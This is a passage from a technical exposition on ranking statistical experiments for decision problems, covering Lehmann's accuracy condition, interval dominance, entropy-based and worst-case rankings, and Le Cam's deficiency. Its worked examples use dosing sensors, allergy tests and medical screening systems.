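A higher reading then shifts the posterior towards higher needs, whatever the prior.

Payoffs are single-crossing if any increase in the action that helps in one state also helps in every higher state. Raising the dose from half a tablet to a whole one harms patients who need half a tablet or none and helps those who need 1 or 1½, so the benefit changes sign only once as the need rises.

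In a monotone decision problem, some optimal policy never lowers the action when the signal rises. Single-crossing payoffs and the likelihood-ratio property together guarantee that such a policy exists, so our dosing system never needs to give a smaller dose for a higher reading.

### Lehmann's accuracy condition

In 1988 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed a way of ranking experiments for such problems. Let $F(x\mid s)$ be the probability that one experiment gives a signal of at most $x$ in state $s$, and let $G(y\mid s)$ be the same for another. For each signal $y$ from $G$, find the signal $T(y,s)$ at the same percentile of $F$ in the same state:

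$$F(T(y,s)\mid s) = G(y\mid s).$$

$F$ is more accurate than $G$ if $T(y,s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, for every $y$.

Suppose one sensor reports the patient's need plus an error that is equally likely to be anywhere within half a tablet either way, a range of width 1. Another has errors of up to three quarters of a tablet either way, a range of width 1.5. A reading of $y$ from the wide sensor has an error of $y-s$. At the same percentile, the narrow sensor's error is two thirds as large, so

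$$T(y,s) = s + \tfrac23(y-s) = \tfrac23 y + \tfrac13 s.$$

This rises with $s$, so the narrow sensor is more accurate.

This makes the narrow sensor better for dosing. Suppose someone with the wide sensor gives a dose equal to its reading, and someone with the narrow sensor sees a reading of 1 and wants to do at least as well. The matching reading on the wide sensor is 1.25 if the patient needs ½ a tablet, 1 if the patient needs 1, and 0.75 if the patient needs 1½. The narrow sensor's owner doesn't know the need and so can't tell which of these doses to copy. But copying would give the largest dose to the patient who needs least. Giving all three patients one tablet is at least as good for each of them, with errors of ½, 0 and ½ instead of ¾, 0 and ¾.

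The general proof works the same way. Imitating the less accurate experiment would mean taking lower actions in higher states, but in an ordered problem some single action does at least as well in every state.

### When the wider sensor is better

*Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) credits Lehmann with the surprising finding that Blackwell's relation can fail to rank two sensors with uniform noise. It fails to rank the two sensors here. Suppose a pharmacist wants to know whether to split a tablet, so the system has to say whether the patient needs a whole number of tablets or a number that includes a half. The table compares the two sensors, and a third whose errors have a range of width 2, when all four needs are equally likely.

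| Task | Width 1 | Width 1.5 | Width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a dose (average error, in tablets) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Say whether the need is at least one tablet (share correct) | 87.5% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Say whether the need includes a half tablet (share correct) | 62.5% | 66.7% | 62.5% |

The sensor of width 1.5 is worse than the narrow one on both ordered tasks but better on the question about half tablets. Away from the ends of the range, a reading from the narrow sensor leaves two neighbouring needs possible, one a whole number and the other not, so the system can only guess. A reading from the sensor of width 1.5 leaves three needs possible, two of them the same kind, so the system can be right two times out of three.

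The sensor of width 2 never does better than the narrow one, because its reading is a garbling of the narrow sensor's reading. Anyone with a narrow reading can toss a coin to decide whether to add or subtract half a tablet, which produces exactly the errors of the sensor of width 2. A similar method works whenever one width is a whole-number multiple of the other.

If the ratio isn't a whole number and needs can take any value over a long range, there is always a task that favours the wider sensor. A narrow reading leaves an interval of length 1, in which every fractional part occurs once, so it gives no information about the fractional part. An interval of length 1.5 contains some fractional parts twice and others once, which allows slightly better guesses. The wider sensor can therefore be better in problems where the right action follows a repeating pattern as the state rises.

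### Noise that points the wrong way

Lehmann's condition is harder to interpret than garbling, but Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, explains it as a variant of garbling called monotone quasi-garbling. Ordinary garbling adds noise that can't depend on the state. In monotone quasi-garbling the noise may depend on the state, but for any given original signal it must tend to produce higher reports in lower states. Without this restriction, state-dependent noise could turn any experiment into any other, so the condition couldn't rank them.

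The wide sensor is a monotone quasi-garbling of the narrow one. To turn a narrow reading $x$ into a wide reading $y$, enlarge its error by half:

$$y = x + \tfrac12(x-s).$$

For a fixed $x$, this is lower when the need is higher. The recipe uses the patient's true need, so no owner of the narrow sensor could carry it out, but that doesn't affect the ranking. This kind of noise weakens the link between high readings and high needs, so it can't help anyone who wants to match the dose to the need.

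Kim proves that Lehmann's condition always implies monotone quasi-garbling. The two are equivalent if the better experiment has the likelihood-ratio property. Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, break the comparison into small steps. Each step replaces a signal either with the next higher one in states below some cut-off or with the next lower one in states above some cut-off. When both experiments have the likelihood-ratio property and every signal is possible in every state, a sequence of these steps, with splitting and merging of signals, turns the more accurate experiment into the less accurate one.

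They use this result to check which measures of information agree with Lehmann's ranking, and find that the expected reduction in entropy does. When two experiments have the likelihood-ratio property, the one that lowers entropy less can't be the more accurate. With four equally likely needs, for example, the narrow sensor lowers entropy by 1.25 bits and the sensor of width 1.5 lowers it by about 0.87.

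### Comparing states two at a time

Ian Jewitt found that if both experiments have the likelihood-ratio property, one is more accurate than the other exactly when it Blackwell-dominates the other for every pair of states taken alone.

The sensors show how this differs from ordinary dominance. Suppose we know that the patient needs either ½ or 1. The narrow sensor identifies the need half of the time and otherwise gives a reading that is equally likely under both needs. The sensor of width 1.5 identifies it only a third of the time, so someone with the narrow sensor could imitate the wide one by discarding a third of the conclusive readings. A similar method works for every pair of needs, but no single method works for all four needs at once, as the question about half tablets shows.

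Cheng and Kim use a version of Jewitt's result that needs only neighbouring states. One experiment is more accurate than another if its ROC curve is never below the other's for any neighbouring pair. Suppose an AI system and a radiologist both grade tumours that have five true levels of severity. If both sets of grades have the likelihood-ratio property, four comparisons of ROC curves are enough to rank them for every ordered task, as long as the grades are used well.

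This test ranks the two experiments from the start of the section. The one with rates of 0%, 50% and 100% has the higher ROC curve both between the first two states and between the last two, so it is better than the nearly worthless one in every ordered problem.

With only two states, knowing that a task is ordered doesn't help rank systems. Blackwell showed that two-action problems are enough to compare systems in this case, and every such problem in which the best action depends on the state is ordered. Systems A and B from the clinic therefore remain unranked.

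### Interval dominance

Lehmann's theorem covers payoffs that fall as the action moves away from an ideal level that rises with the state. Neither this class of payoffs nor the class of single-crossing payoffs contains the other. Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, found a condition that includes both.

Their example is a firm that chooses the capacity of a plant before it knows demand. Suppose each unit sells for 1 and each unit of capacity costs 0.2. Production costs 0.1 per unit when demand is 10 and 0.7 per unit when demand is 20. The best capacity equals demand in both cases, so the best plant is larger when demand is higher. But the payoffs aren't single-crossing, because a capacity of 30 earns more than a capacity of 4 when demand is low (3.0 against 2.8) and less when demand is high (0 against 0.4).

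This reversal doesn't affect the firm's choice, because a capacity of 30 is never the best option between 4 and 30. Quah and Strulovici's condition, the interval dominance order, excludes such comparisons. If a higher action is at least as good in some state as a lower action and every action between them, it must also be at least as good as the lower one in every higher state, and strictly better if it was strictly better in the original state.

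They prove that the more accurate of two experiments is worth at least as much at every prior if payoffs satisfy this condition, the less accurate experiment has the likelihood-ratio property, and both are used optimally. A converse also holds when there are two states and two actions, and each action is better in a different state. In that case, if an experiment with the likelihood-ratio property isn't more accurate than another, the other is worth more at some prior.

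The result also holds state by state. For any policy that uses the less accurate experiment, some policy that uses the more accurate one has no higher expected loss in any state. In the dosing task, a hospital can therefore replace the wide sensor with the narrow one without making dosing worse on average for patients with any particular need. Blackwell dominance gives the same kind of guarantee for all problems, not only ordered ones.

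Quah and Strulovici apply this to a fund manager who divides a pool of money between a safe and a risky asset on behalf of many investors. The investors differ in how likely they think each return is and in how much risk they want to take. If the manager gets a more accurate signal, the manager can switch to a policy that makes every investor at least as well off in expectation, judged by that investor's own beliefs and tastes.

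By a related theorem, when the payoffs satisfy interval dominance and the signals have the likelihood-ratio property, any policy that sometimes lowers the action as the signal rises has an alternative that never does so and is at least as good in every state. For example, if a dosing system sometimes gives less after a higher reading, then under these conditions some increasing policy has an expected loss no higher at any level of need.

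### When the prior is known

Quah and Strulovici show that knowing how common each state is doesn't let a user rank more pairs of agents if the payoffs can be any single-crossing ones. Changing the prior is equivalent to rescaling the payoffs in each state, as we saw with Blackwell's relation, and rescaled payoffs remain single-crossing.

Athey and Levin (2001), in *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems*, get a finer ranking by fixing the prior and narrowing the class of payoffs. One such class requires that the benefit of a higher action never shrink as the state rises. Single-crossing requires only that the benefit not go from positive to negative as the state rises.

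Their three-state example can describe two tests for an illness that is equally likely to be mild, moderate or severe.

| Severity | Test D positive | Test E positive |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25% | 25% |
| Moderate | 62.5% | 50% |
| Severe | 62.5% | 75% |

Neither test is more accurate in Lehmann's sense, because D better distinguishes mild from moderate illness, while only E distinguishes moderate from severe. But both tests are positive half of the time, and patients who test positive on E tend to be sicker. Of these patients, 50% have severe illness and 17% have mild illness, compared with 42% and 17% for D. By Athey and Levin's theorem, E is worth at least as much as D whenever the benefit of a stronger treatment never decreases as severity increases.

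In general, the theorem compares the average posteriors after each source's highest signals, such as the top 10% or the top 20%. For this class of payoffs, one source is worth at least as much as another exactly when, for every such share, its top signals give at least as high an average probability that the state exceeds any given level. For both sources, a higher signal must never lower the probability that the state exceeds any given level, a weaker condition than the likelihood-ratio property. Other classes of payoffs, including some that arise in investment, need different ways of ordering the posteriors.

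To see what the restriction on payoffs does, suppose a drug has a benefit of −2 for mild illness, 1 for moderate and 1.5 for severe. Doctors who treat after a positive test gain 0.375 per patient with E and 0.354 with D. If the benefit is instead 1.5 for moderate illness and 1 for severe, the gain is 0.333 with E and still 0.354 with D. These payoffs are still single-crossing, but the benefit no longer keeps growing with severity.

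Changing the prior can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the benefits are the original ones, but 45% of patients have mild cases, 45% moderate and 10% severe. D is then worth 0.150 and E 0.113, because E's advantage in finding severe cases matters less. Athey and Levin prove that if the ranking must hold for every prior, this narrower class of payoffs gives the same ranking as all single-crossing payoffs. Their extra rankings therefore depend on both knowing the prior and ruling out drugs that help less in severe cases.

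### Signals without the likelihood-ratio property

Lehmann's condition can give the wrong answer when signals don't have the likelihood-ratio property. Kim has an example with four ranges of states, which we can read as four levels of severity, and a system with four outputs. In each state, two of the outputs are equally likely:

| Severity | Possible outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 |
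| 3 | 2 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 |

A simpler system reports "low" when the original gives output 1 or 2 and "high" when it gives output 3 or 4. The simpler system is a garbling of the original, so the original is at least as good in every decision problem. But the original isn't more accurate by Lehmann's condition. Its outputs don't have the likelihood-ratio property under any numbering, because output 2 is possible only at levels 1 and 3 and output 3 only at levels 2 and 4. Monotone quasi-garbling does rank this pair correctly, since every garbling is also a monotone quasi-garbling.

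Di Tillio and colleagues point out a weakness of this ranking, which is that it depends on how the weaker experiment's signals are numbered and isn't always transitive. In their example, $f$ ranks above $g$ and $g$ above $h$, but $f$ doesn't rank above $h$. Although $f$ is a garbling of $g$, it ranks above $g$ because $g$'s signals are numbered backwards, with the higher one pointing to lower states. The comparison covers only problems in which higher signals from $g$ call for higher actions, and with this numbering, $g$ is useless in those problems.

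Di Tillio and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing experiments over all problems that satisfy interval dominance, whether or not higher signals call for higher actions. They study the case with three states in which the better experiment has two signals. If that experiment has the likelihood-ratio property, it dominates another exactly when the other's signals never give stronger evidence than its own, in either direction, about neighbouring states. The weaker experiment can have any number of signals and doesn't need the likelihood-ratio property. If the better experiment lacks the property, it dominates only its own garblings, so restricting attention to ordered problems doesn't let it dominate any more experiments.

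### Actions with several parts

A dose is a single number, but many actions have several parts, so it may be unclear which of two actions is higher. Kim extends the theory to such actions if they have an order, possibly partial, that meets two conditions. First, there must be an optimal policy under the weaker experiment that never chooses a lower action after a higher signal. Second, for any plan that takes lower actions in higher states, there must be a single action that is at least as good as the plan in every state. The imitation argument relies only on these two conditions, so when they hold, an experiment that is better in the sense of monotone quasi-garbling is worth at least as much as the weaker one.

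The right order isn't always obvious. Kim considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values a product and offers a menu of quantities and prices. If the seller becomes more confident that the buyer values it highly, the seller profits by cutting the quantities meant for buyers with lower valuations. Those options then tempt a high-valuation buyer less, so the seller can charge that buyer more. Menus with smaller quantities therefore count as "higher." With this order and some standard assumptions about costs and demand, more accurate information about the buyer is never worth less.

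Other tasks have no suitable order. Suppose the dosing system must choose a dose and also tell the pharmacist whether the patient's need includes a half tablet. The narrow sensor is better for the dose, and the sensor of width 1.5 is better for the message. According to the sensor table, the wider sensor is better overall if a wrong message is worse than a dosing error of 1.5 tablets. The best dose and the best message can even look inconsistent. If the possible needs are 0, ½ and 1 tablet, the system should give half a tablet, which minimizes the expected error, and tell the pharmacist that the need is probably a whole number.

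### Tasks with no natural order

States can have one natural order for payoffs and another for signals. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a firm whose profits depend on the next parliament. The firm does worst under a left-dominated parliament, better under a right-dominated one and best under a centrist one. Political polls, however, order the outcomes from left to centre to right.

Suppose left-dominated, centrist and right-dominated parliaments are equally likely, and a poll leans right 20% of the time before a left-dominated one, 50% before a centrist one and 80% before a right-dominated one. An investment gains 2 under a centrist parliament and loses 1 under either of the others. The poll is worthless for this decision because the firm needs to know whether the centre will win, and the investment's expected gain is zero whichever way the poll leans. A survey of business confidence that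 was positive 49% of the time before a left-dominated parliament, 50% before a right-dominated one and 51% before a centrist one would be worth slightly more, even though it is much worse than the poll at distinguishing left from right.

Reordering the states doesn't always solve the problem. For the question about half tablets, we could list the needs as 0, 1, ½ and 1½, so that "includes a half" is the right answer for the last two. The payoffs would then be single-crossing, but the sensor readings would no longer have the likelihood-ratio property. A reading between 0 and ½ is evidence for both of those needs and against 1, which now falls between them in the list. For some tasks, such as finding out which of three drugs a patient is allergic to, neither the states nor the actions have an obvious order.

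## How the choice of task family fixes the ranking

Besides putting states and actions in order, an evaluator can narrow a comparison by limiting the number of actions, considering only one kind of user, or looking at a single task. With a smaller family, we can rank at least as many pairs of agents, and with a single problem and a stated prior, we can rank them all. But we can't infer from the ranking how the agents compare on the problems left out.

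Some families overlap without either containing the other, such as two-action problems and ordered problems. Saying whether a patient's dose includes a half tablet is a two-action problem with no useful order, while choosing among four doses is an ordered problem with more than two actions.

### Limiting the number of actions

In 1953 Blackwell introduced comparisons over problems with at most $k$ actions. A ranking that holds for $k+1$ actions also holds for $k$. With two states, as we saw, the number of actions makes no difference. With more states, the rankings for two actions, three actions and so on, up to the number of states, are all different in general, according to an unpublished paper by Stein that Bertschinger and Rauh cite.

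A larger version of the earlier allergy example shows how they differ. Suppose a patient is allergic to exactly one of four drugs. An all-or-nothing test either identifies the dangerous drug or gives a blank. A safe-drug test always names one of the three safe drugs, chosen at random. The all-or-nothing test is at least as good in every problem with $k$ actions if blanks are rare enough:

| Number of actions | Largest share of blanks |
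|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 or more | 0 |

With only three actions, a doctor who uses the safe-drug test must take the same action after at least two of its four reports, say "drug 1 is safe" and "drug 2 is safe". Whichever drug is dangerous, the test gives one of these two reports at least a third of the time, so she takes that action at least that often. If the all-or-nothing test comes back blank no more than a third of the time, a doctor who uses it can take that same action after every blank. When the result isn't blank, she knows which drug is dangerous and can choose her actions at random so that, counting the blanks, she takes each action as often as the first doctor would when that drug is dangerous.

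With four actions, the doctor can respond differently to each report, and then, as in the three-drug example, no response to a blank can reproduce the safe-drug test. If she must prescribe one of the four drugs, the safe-drug test is better even when the other test is blank only 1% of the time.

### Two actions: the linear-Blackwell order

Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, studies the two-action ranking under the name "linear-Blackwell order". Let $d_s$ be the advantage of one action over the other in state $s$, multiplied by the prior. $P$ ranks above $Q$ if, for every choice of these numbers,

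$$\sum_x \Big(\sum_s d_s P(x\mid s)\Big)^+ \;\ge\; \sum_y \Big(\sum_s d_s Q(y\mid s)\Big)^+ .$$

Each side is the gain from using the experiment instead of always taking the second action.

Chen proves that two other conditions are equivalent to this one. The first is that for any rule that turns $Q$'s signals into a probability of treatment, some rule based on $P$ gives the same probability of treatment in every state. This extends the comparison of ROC regions to more than two states, with one axis for each state. The second condition concerns numbers assigned to the states, such as the cost of a patient's care in each state. For every such assignment, the expected value of the number after a signal from $P$ must be a mean-preserving spread of its expected value after a signal from $Q$.

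Blackwell dominance is stricter because it requires $P$'s owner to match the probabilities of all the actions at once. If half of the all-or-nothing test's results are blank, its user can match how often the other doctor prescribes any one of the four drugs to each kind of patient, but she can't do this for all four together.

Chen uses the same pair of tests with any number of states, and argues that the all-or-nothing test should intuitively count as more informative when blanks are rare. But with ten drugs, the two-action ranking places that test higher even when eight results in nine are blank. The ranking is then a poor guide for a doctor who needs only one safe drug, because she would be much better off with the other test.

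Limiting problems to two actions doesn't always rank more pairs of experiments. Chen shows that, with finitely many signals, the linear-Blackwell and Blackwell orders coincide if the better experiment has no redundant signals, meaning that no signal's column of probabilities is a combination of the others. The earlier experiment with rates of 0%, 50% and 100% has no redundant signals, so it still fails to dominate the nearly worthless one. The bet that showed this failure had only two actions. Requiring an order on the states did rank that pair.

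The two-action ranking also covers some problems with many actions. Suppose the actions lie on a line and, whatever the agent believes, the expected payoff never falls and then rises again along the line. Chen proves that the value of such a problem is a sum of the values of two-action problems. For example, a doctor choosing a dose to minimize the average error can ask whether to go from no tablets to half a tablet, then from half a tablet to a whole one, and stop at the first "no". This doesn't work for choosing a drug because, whichever drug we put in the middle of the line, the doctor may think it the most dangerous. She would then reject the first step even though a later drug is safe.

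### Paying for performance

A similar comparison arises when an employer can't observe a worker's effort and must base pay on a noisy measure of the results. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, asks when one measure always lets the employer motivate the worker at least as cheaply as another. The answer depends on which payments are possible. The table gives the conditions for $P$ to rank above $Q$, from strictest to loosest.

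| Family of problems | Condition |
|---|---|
| All decision problems | $Q = PK$, where $K$ has non-negative entries and rows that sum to one |
| Two-action decisions, and the cost of incentives in general | Every sum of columns of $Q$ is a sum of columns of $P$ with weights between 0 and 1 |
| The cost of incentives when the worker is risk-neutral and pay can't be negative but has no upper limit | $Q = PK$, where $K$ has non-negative entries |
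| Whether any pay scheme can induce a given action | $Q = PK$ for any matrix $K$ |

The third condition, called weighted garbling, holds for the version of the allergy tests that has three drugs and gives a blank result half the time. If we count each identification twice and ignore the blanks, we get the probabilities of the safe-drug test. A doctor can't weight patients this way, but an employer can apply the same weights to wages by paying double after an informative result and nothing after a blank. The results on costs assume that effort doesn't change the worker's attitude to risk.

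The second condition can be harder to check than Blackwell dominance. If $Q$ has 100 signals, there are about $10^{30}$ sums of columns to check, while Blackwell dominance can be checked with a single linear programme. Chen's formula replaces the list of sums with a search over one number per state. It is most useful when there are few states or the signals are continuous.

### Investors and entropy

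Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2013), in *Entropy and the Value of Information for Investors*, found a family that ranks every pair of experiments but includes many users and many problems. An investor with a known prior can buy information before choosing an asset or keeping the money. No asset has a positive expected gain under the prior, so a risk-averse investor has no reason to invest without new information. The investors never risk losing everything, and their relative risk aversion (their dislike of risking a given share of their wealth) doesn't fall as they get richer.

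One experiment ranks above another if, at any price at which all of these investors would refuse the first, they would all refuse the second too. The ranking therefore compares the highest price that anyone in the family would pay for each. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano prove that this ranking orders experiments by how much they lower expected entropy.

The proof relies on an investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. The assumptions imply that every other investor in the family is at least as risk-averse, and that this one will pay the most for information. Suppose this investor can bet on each state at fair odds. With prior $p$ and posterior $q$, the best plan is to put a share $q(s)$ of wealth on each state $s$, which multiplies wealth by $q(s)/p(s)$ if $s$ occurs. The expected gain in the logarithm of wealth is

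$$\sum_s q(s)\log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}.$$

Averaged over all signals, this equals the expected fall in entropy, $I$, so the investor will pay up to a share $1-2^{-I}$ of wealth for the experiment.

The 2011 working paper *Entropy and the value of information for investors* compares two tests for three equally likely states. Test F shows whether the state is 3 but can't separate 1 from 2. Test G separates 1 from 3 perfectly. In state 2, it gives the same result as in state 3 90% of the time and the same result as in state 1 the other 10%.

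| | Test F | Test G |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the state is 3 (share correct) | 100% | 70% |
| Say whether the state is 1 (share correct) | 67% | 97% |
| Fall in entropy, in bits | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Highest price, as a share of wealth | 47% | 42% |

Two-action problems don't rank these tests. Ranking them by how much they lower entropy puts F first, but this depends on the prior. If state 3 has a probability of 10% and the others 45% each, G ranks first because it still lowers entropy by 0.79 bits, while F lowers it by only 0.47. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no numerical index can represent their ranking at all priors.

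They also write that F is more valuable than G "for every investment problem we consider", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. Suppose the investor with logarithmic utility has access to only one asset, which gains 2 per unit invested in state 1 and loses 1 in the other states. This asset satisfies their conditions because its expected gain is zero at the equal prior. The investor would pay up to about 4% of wealth for F and about 24% for G. Entropy gives the highest price across the family, and the ranking can reverse in individual problems.

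### When a ranking by value is also a ranking by noise

Blackwell's relation has two descriptions, one in terms of value and one in terms of added noise. Yang and Yang determine which other rankings have two such descriptions. They represent each problem by its value function, which gives the best expected payoff at each posterior. A ranking by value has a matching description in terms of information exactly when we can define it by a family of value functions that is closed under taking maxima, meaning that if $g_1$ and $g_2$ belong to the family, so does $\max\{g_1, g_2\}$.

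This means that if the family contains two problems, it must also contain the problem of seeing the signal and then choosing which of the two to face. The family of two-action problems fails this condition. Suppose there are three drugs, and the all-or-nothing test is blank half the time. As before, a safe drug is worth 1 and the dangerous one −5. One pharmacy stocks drugs 1 and 2, and another stocks only drug 3.

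| Where the doctor can send the patient | All-or-nothing test | Safe-drug test |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy with drugs 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pharmacy with drug 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Either pharmacy | 0 | 1 |

The tests tie at each pharmacy, but the safe-drug test is better once the doctor can choose between the pharmacies. An evaluator who compared the tests separately at each pharmacy would miss this difference. The same can happen whenever people see an AI system's output before they decide what to use it for.

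The condition is necessary because, from any starting belief, further information that doesn't lower the average of $g_1$ or of $g_2$ can't lower the average of their maximum either. The maximum equals one of the two at the starting belief, and afterwards it is at least as high as that one. So if every ranked pair differs by information of this kind, letting people choose between problems can never reverse a ranking, but at the pharmacies it does.

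The condition is restrictive when agents use Bayes' rule. Posteriors average to the prior, so a problem with only one action has the same value under every experiment, and adding it to a family changes no rankings. Every decision problem is a choice among one-action problems, so a family that includes them all and is closed under taking maxima includes every decision problem. Yang and Yang conclude that no ranking that orders more pairs than Blackwell's can have both descriptions. This excludes the linear-Blackwell order, Lehmann's order and the entropy ranking.

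Lehmann's order can be described in terms of noise, as monotone quasi-garbling, but that noise depends on the true state. Yang and Yang require a rule that sets which changes are allowed from each belief separately. A family can meet their condition by including more than ordinary decision problems, such as problems in which one person tries to persuade another, but the ranking then covers no more pairs than Blackwell's.

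### Judging by the worst case

We can also rank more pairs by changing how people evaluate their options, without leaving out any payoffs. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a decision maker who doesn't know the prior but sees how often each signal occurs in the whole population. Several priors may fit these frequencies. The decision maker judges each action by its expected payoff under the worst of them, and chooses one action for everyone.

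Rosenthal proves that $P$ is at least as good as $Q$ in every such problem exactly when $Q = PK$ for some matrix $K$, which may have negative entries. This is the condition in the last row of the table on incentives. It is weaker than Blackwell's condition, which also requires $K$ to be a garbling.

Systems A, B and C from the clinic tie in this ranking because each reveals the exact share of patients who are sick, as a perfect test would. For example, A raises an alarm for 90% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones. If 65% of patients trigger an alarm, half of all patients must be sick, since $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. The ranking suits a health ministry choosing one policy for the whole population, but not a doctor deciding about each patient.

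With three states, the ranking can even favour the test that is worse for individual patients. In Rosenthal's example, which we can read as two tests for three strains of a virus, a sharp test always shows whether a patient has strain 1 but can't separate strains 2 and 3. A noisy test has three results:

| Strain | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
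| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The sharp test is better for deciding which patients have strain 1, but the noisy test's results can be used to work out how common each of the three strains is overall. Suppose the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, and a government must buy one vaccine that protects against a single strain. With the noisy test, it buys the vaccine for strain 2 and protects half of the infected population. With the sharp test, it knows only that strains 2 and 3 together make up 80%. Either of those could be absent, so the government gets the best worst case by buying the vaccine for strain 1, which protects 20%.

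Experiments can also be ranked by their worst case, meaning their lowest value across a list of decision problems. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, study someone who has made a finite number of strict comparisons between experiments. If these comparisons fit some preference that respects Blackwell's relation and is convex, which means that mixing two equally good options never makes the result worse, then there is a finite list of problems whose worst-case ranking agrees with every comparison.

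Across the clinic's two problems with lopsided costs, A and B each have a worst loss of 0.50. The random mixture of A and B described earlier, in which the source of each reading is known, has a loss of 0.475 in both problems. Ranking by the worst case therefore places the mixture above either system alone.

### What an evaluator has to state

Suppose an evaluator reports that system A is at least as good as system B for screening. This claim is too vague to check. A precise version is that A is at least as good when patients are either sick or healthy, half of them are sick, the only actions are to treat them or send them home, and a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. We have already seen the ranking reverse when we change how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and changing any other part of the claim can reverse it too.

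If only 20% of patients are sick and the two errors are equally bad, A's user does best by treating no one, with a loss of 0.20. B's user treats after an alarm and has a lower loss of 0.16.

Even an action that looks irrelevant can affect the ranking. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) points out that bundling problems together changes the family, and so does adding actions that are not correct in any state. The biopsy that put B ahead of A was such an action, since anyone who knew the patient's condition would either treat the patient or send them home.

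The states have to include every difference that affects the payoffs. Suppose a quarter of sick patients have early disease, and treatment helps only them. A could detect 60% of early cases and all late ones, and B 90% of early cases and half of the late ones. Their overall detection rates would still be 90% and 60%. But B would find more of the patients who can benefit and raise fewer alarms for everyone else.

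An evaluator doesn't always have to fix each item separately. With two states and two actions, A is at least as good as B whenever

$$p \times (\text{cost of a miss}) \;\ge\; (1-p) \times (\text{cost of a false alarm}),$$

where $p$ is the share of patients who are sick. A hospital where 10% of patients are sick can therefore rely on the ranking if it considers a miss at least nine times as bad as a false alarm.

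## Near-dominance and repeated observation

Blackwell's experiment, whose signal is positive with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in the three states, doesn't dominate the nearly worthless one with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. So far we have dealt with such failures by excluding some decision problems. We can also keep every problem and ask how much anyone could lose by choosing the experiment that looks better.

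### Le Cam's deficiency

Suppose the owner of an experiment $P$ tries to imitate another experiment $Q$ by garbling. Even if no garbling reproduces $Q$ exactly, some come closer than others. Le Cam's deficiency is the error of the best garbling, measured in the state where that garbling does worst:

$$\delta(P,Q) = \min_K \max_s \tfrac12 \sum_y \big|\,Q(y\mid s) - (PK)(y\mid s)\,\big|.$$

It is zero exactly when $P$ dominates $Q$, and a linear programme can find it. (Liu leaves out the factor of ½, which doubles the figure.)

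If the owner of Blackwell's experiment reports "positive" with probability $a$ after a positive signal and $b$ after a negative one, the rates of positive reports in the three states are $b$, $(a+b)/2$ and $a$. As we saw, these can't match 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 exactly. The closest match is $b = 0.4875$ and $a = 0.5175$, which misses each rate by 0.0025, so the deficiency is 0.0025. In the other direction the deficiency is about 0.485, because the weak experiment gives only a very poor approximation of Blackwell's.

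A small deficiency limits what $P$'s owner can lose. Whatever policy for $Q$ the owner applies to the imitated signals, the expected payoff in each state falls by at most $\delta$ times the difference between the best and worst payoffs in that state. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most $\delta$, whatever the prior. Some problem has a loss of exactly $\delta$, by a minimax argument like the one Börgers used.

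The earlier bet, which paid 1 in the first and third states and lost 2 in the second, is as bad for Blackwell's experiment as this bound allows. The payoffs from betting and not betting differ by 1, 2 and 1 in the three states, or 4/3 on average. The bound is therefore $4/3 \times 0.0025$, or about 0.0033, which is exactly what the bet was worth to someone with the weak experiment.

For the clinic's systems A and B, the deficiency is 3/26, or about 0.115, in each direction, the same as their informativeness gap. A clinic could therefore lose far more by choosing the wrong one of these two.

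### A guaranteed share of the value

Le Cam's deficiency measures an absolute loss. Blackwell's experiment loses only 0.0033 on the bet, but that is the entire value of information about it. In *Weighted Garbling*, Kim and Obara (2026) ask when one experiment always keeps at least a fixed share of the other's value, meaning the gain over acting on the prior alone.

Their condition is the weighted garbling from the comparison of incentive schemes, $Q = PK$, where $K$ has non-negative entries but its rows don't have to sum to one. The sum of row $x$ is the weight $\gamma_x$ on signal $x$. Kim and Obara prove that if $K$ is chosen to make the largest weight, $\beta$, as small as possible, $P$ is worth at least $1/\beta$ as much as $Q$ in every problem, and no larger share holds in all of them. If no non-negative $K$ satisfies $Q = PK$, no positive share holds in every problem.

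To get this share, $P$'s owner can toss a biased coin after each signal $x$, with probability $\gamma_x/\beta$ of heads. The weights average 1 in every state, so the overall probability of heads is $1/\beta$ in every state, and the result of the toss alone carries no information about the state. After heads, the owner draws a report in proportion to the entries in row $x$ of $K$, and these reports have exactly $Q$'s probabilities. After tails, the owner takes the action that is best without information. The owner therefore gets the full value of $Q$ a fraction $1/\beta$ of the time and does as well as without information the rest of the time.

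In the allergy example with three drugs and half of the results blank, the weights were 2 on identifications and 0 on blanks, so the all-or-nothing test always keeps at least half of the safe-drug test's value. The doctor who had to prescribe one of the drugs earned 0 with the all-or-nothing test, 1 with the safe-drug test, and −1 with no test. The tests therefore gained 1 and 2, so the bound is exact. If the all-or-nothing test is blank only 1% of the time, it still doesn't dominate, but it keeps at least 99% of the safe-drug test's value in every problem.

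Giving some weight to blanks, the cases where a system gives no result, can improve the guarantee. Suppose one system gives no result half of the time and is otherwise right 90% of the time, while another always gives a result and is right 80% of the time. Ignoring the blanks guarantees the first system only half of the second system's value. Weighting blanks by 0.5 and results by 1.5, and replacing each blank with a coin flip, raises the guaranteed share to two thirds.

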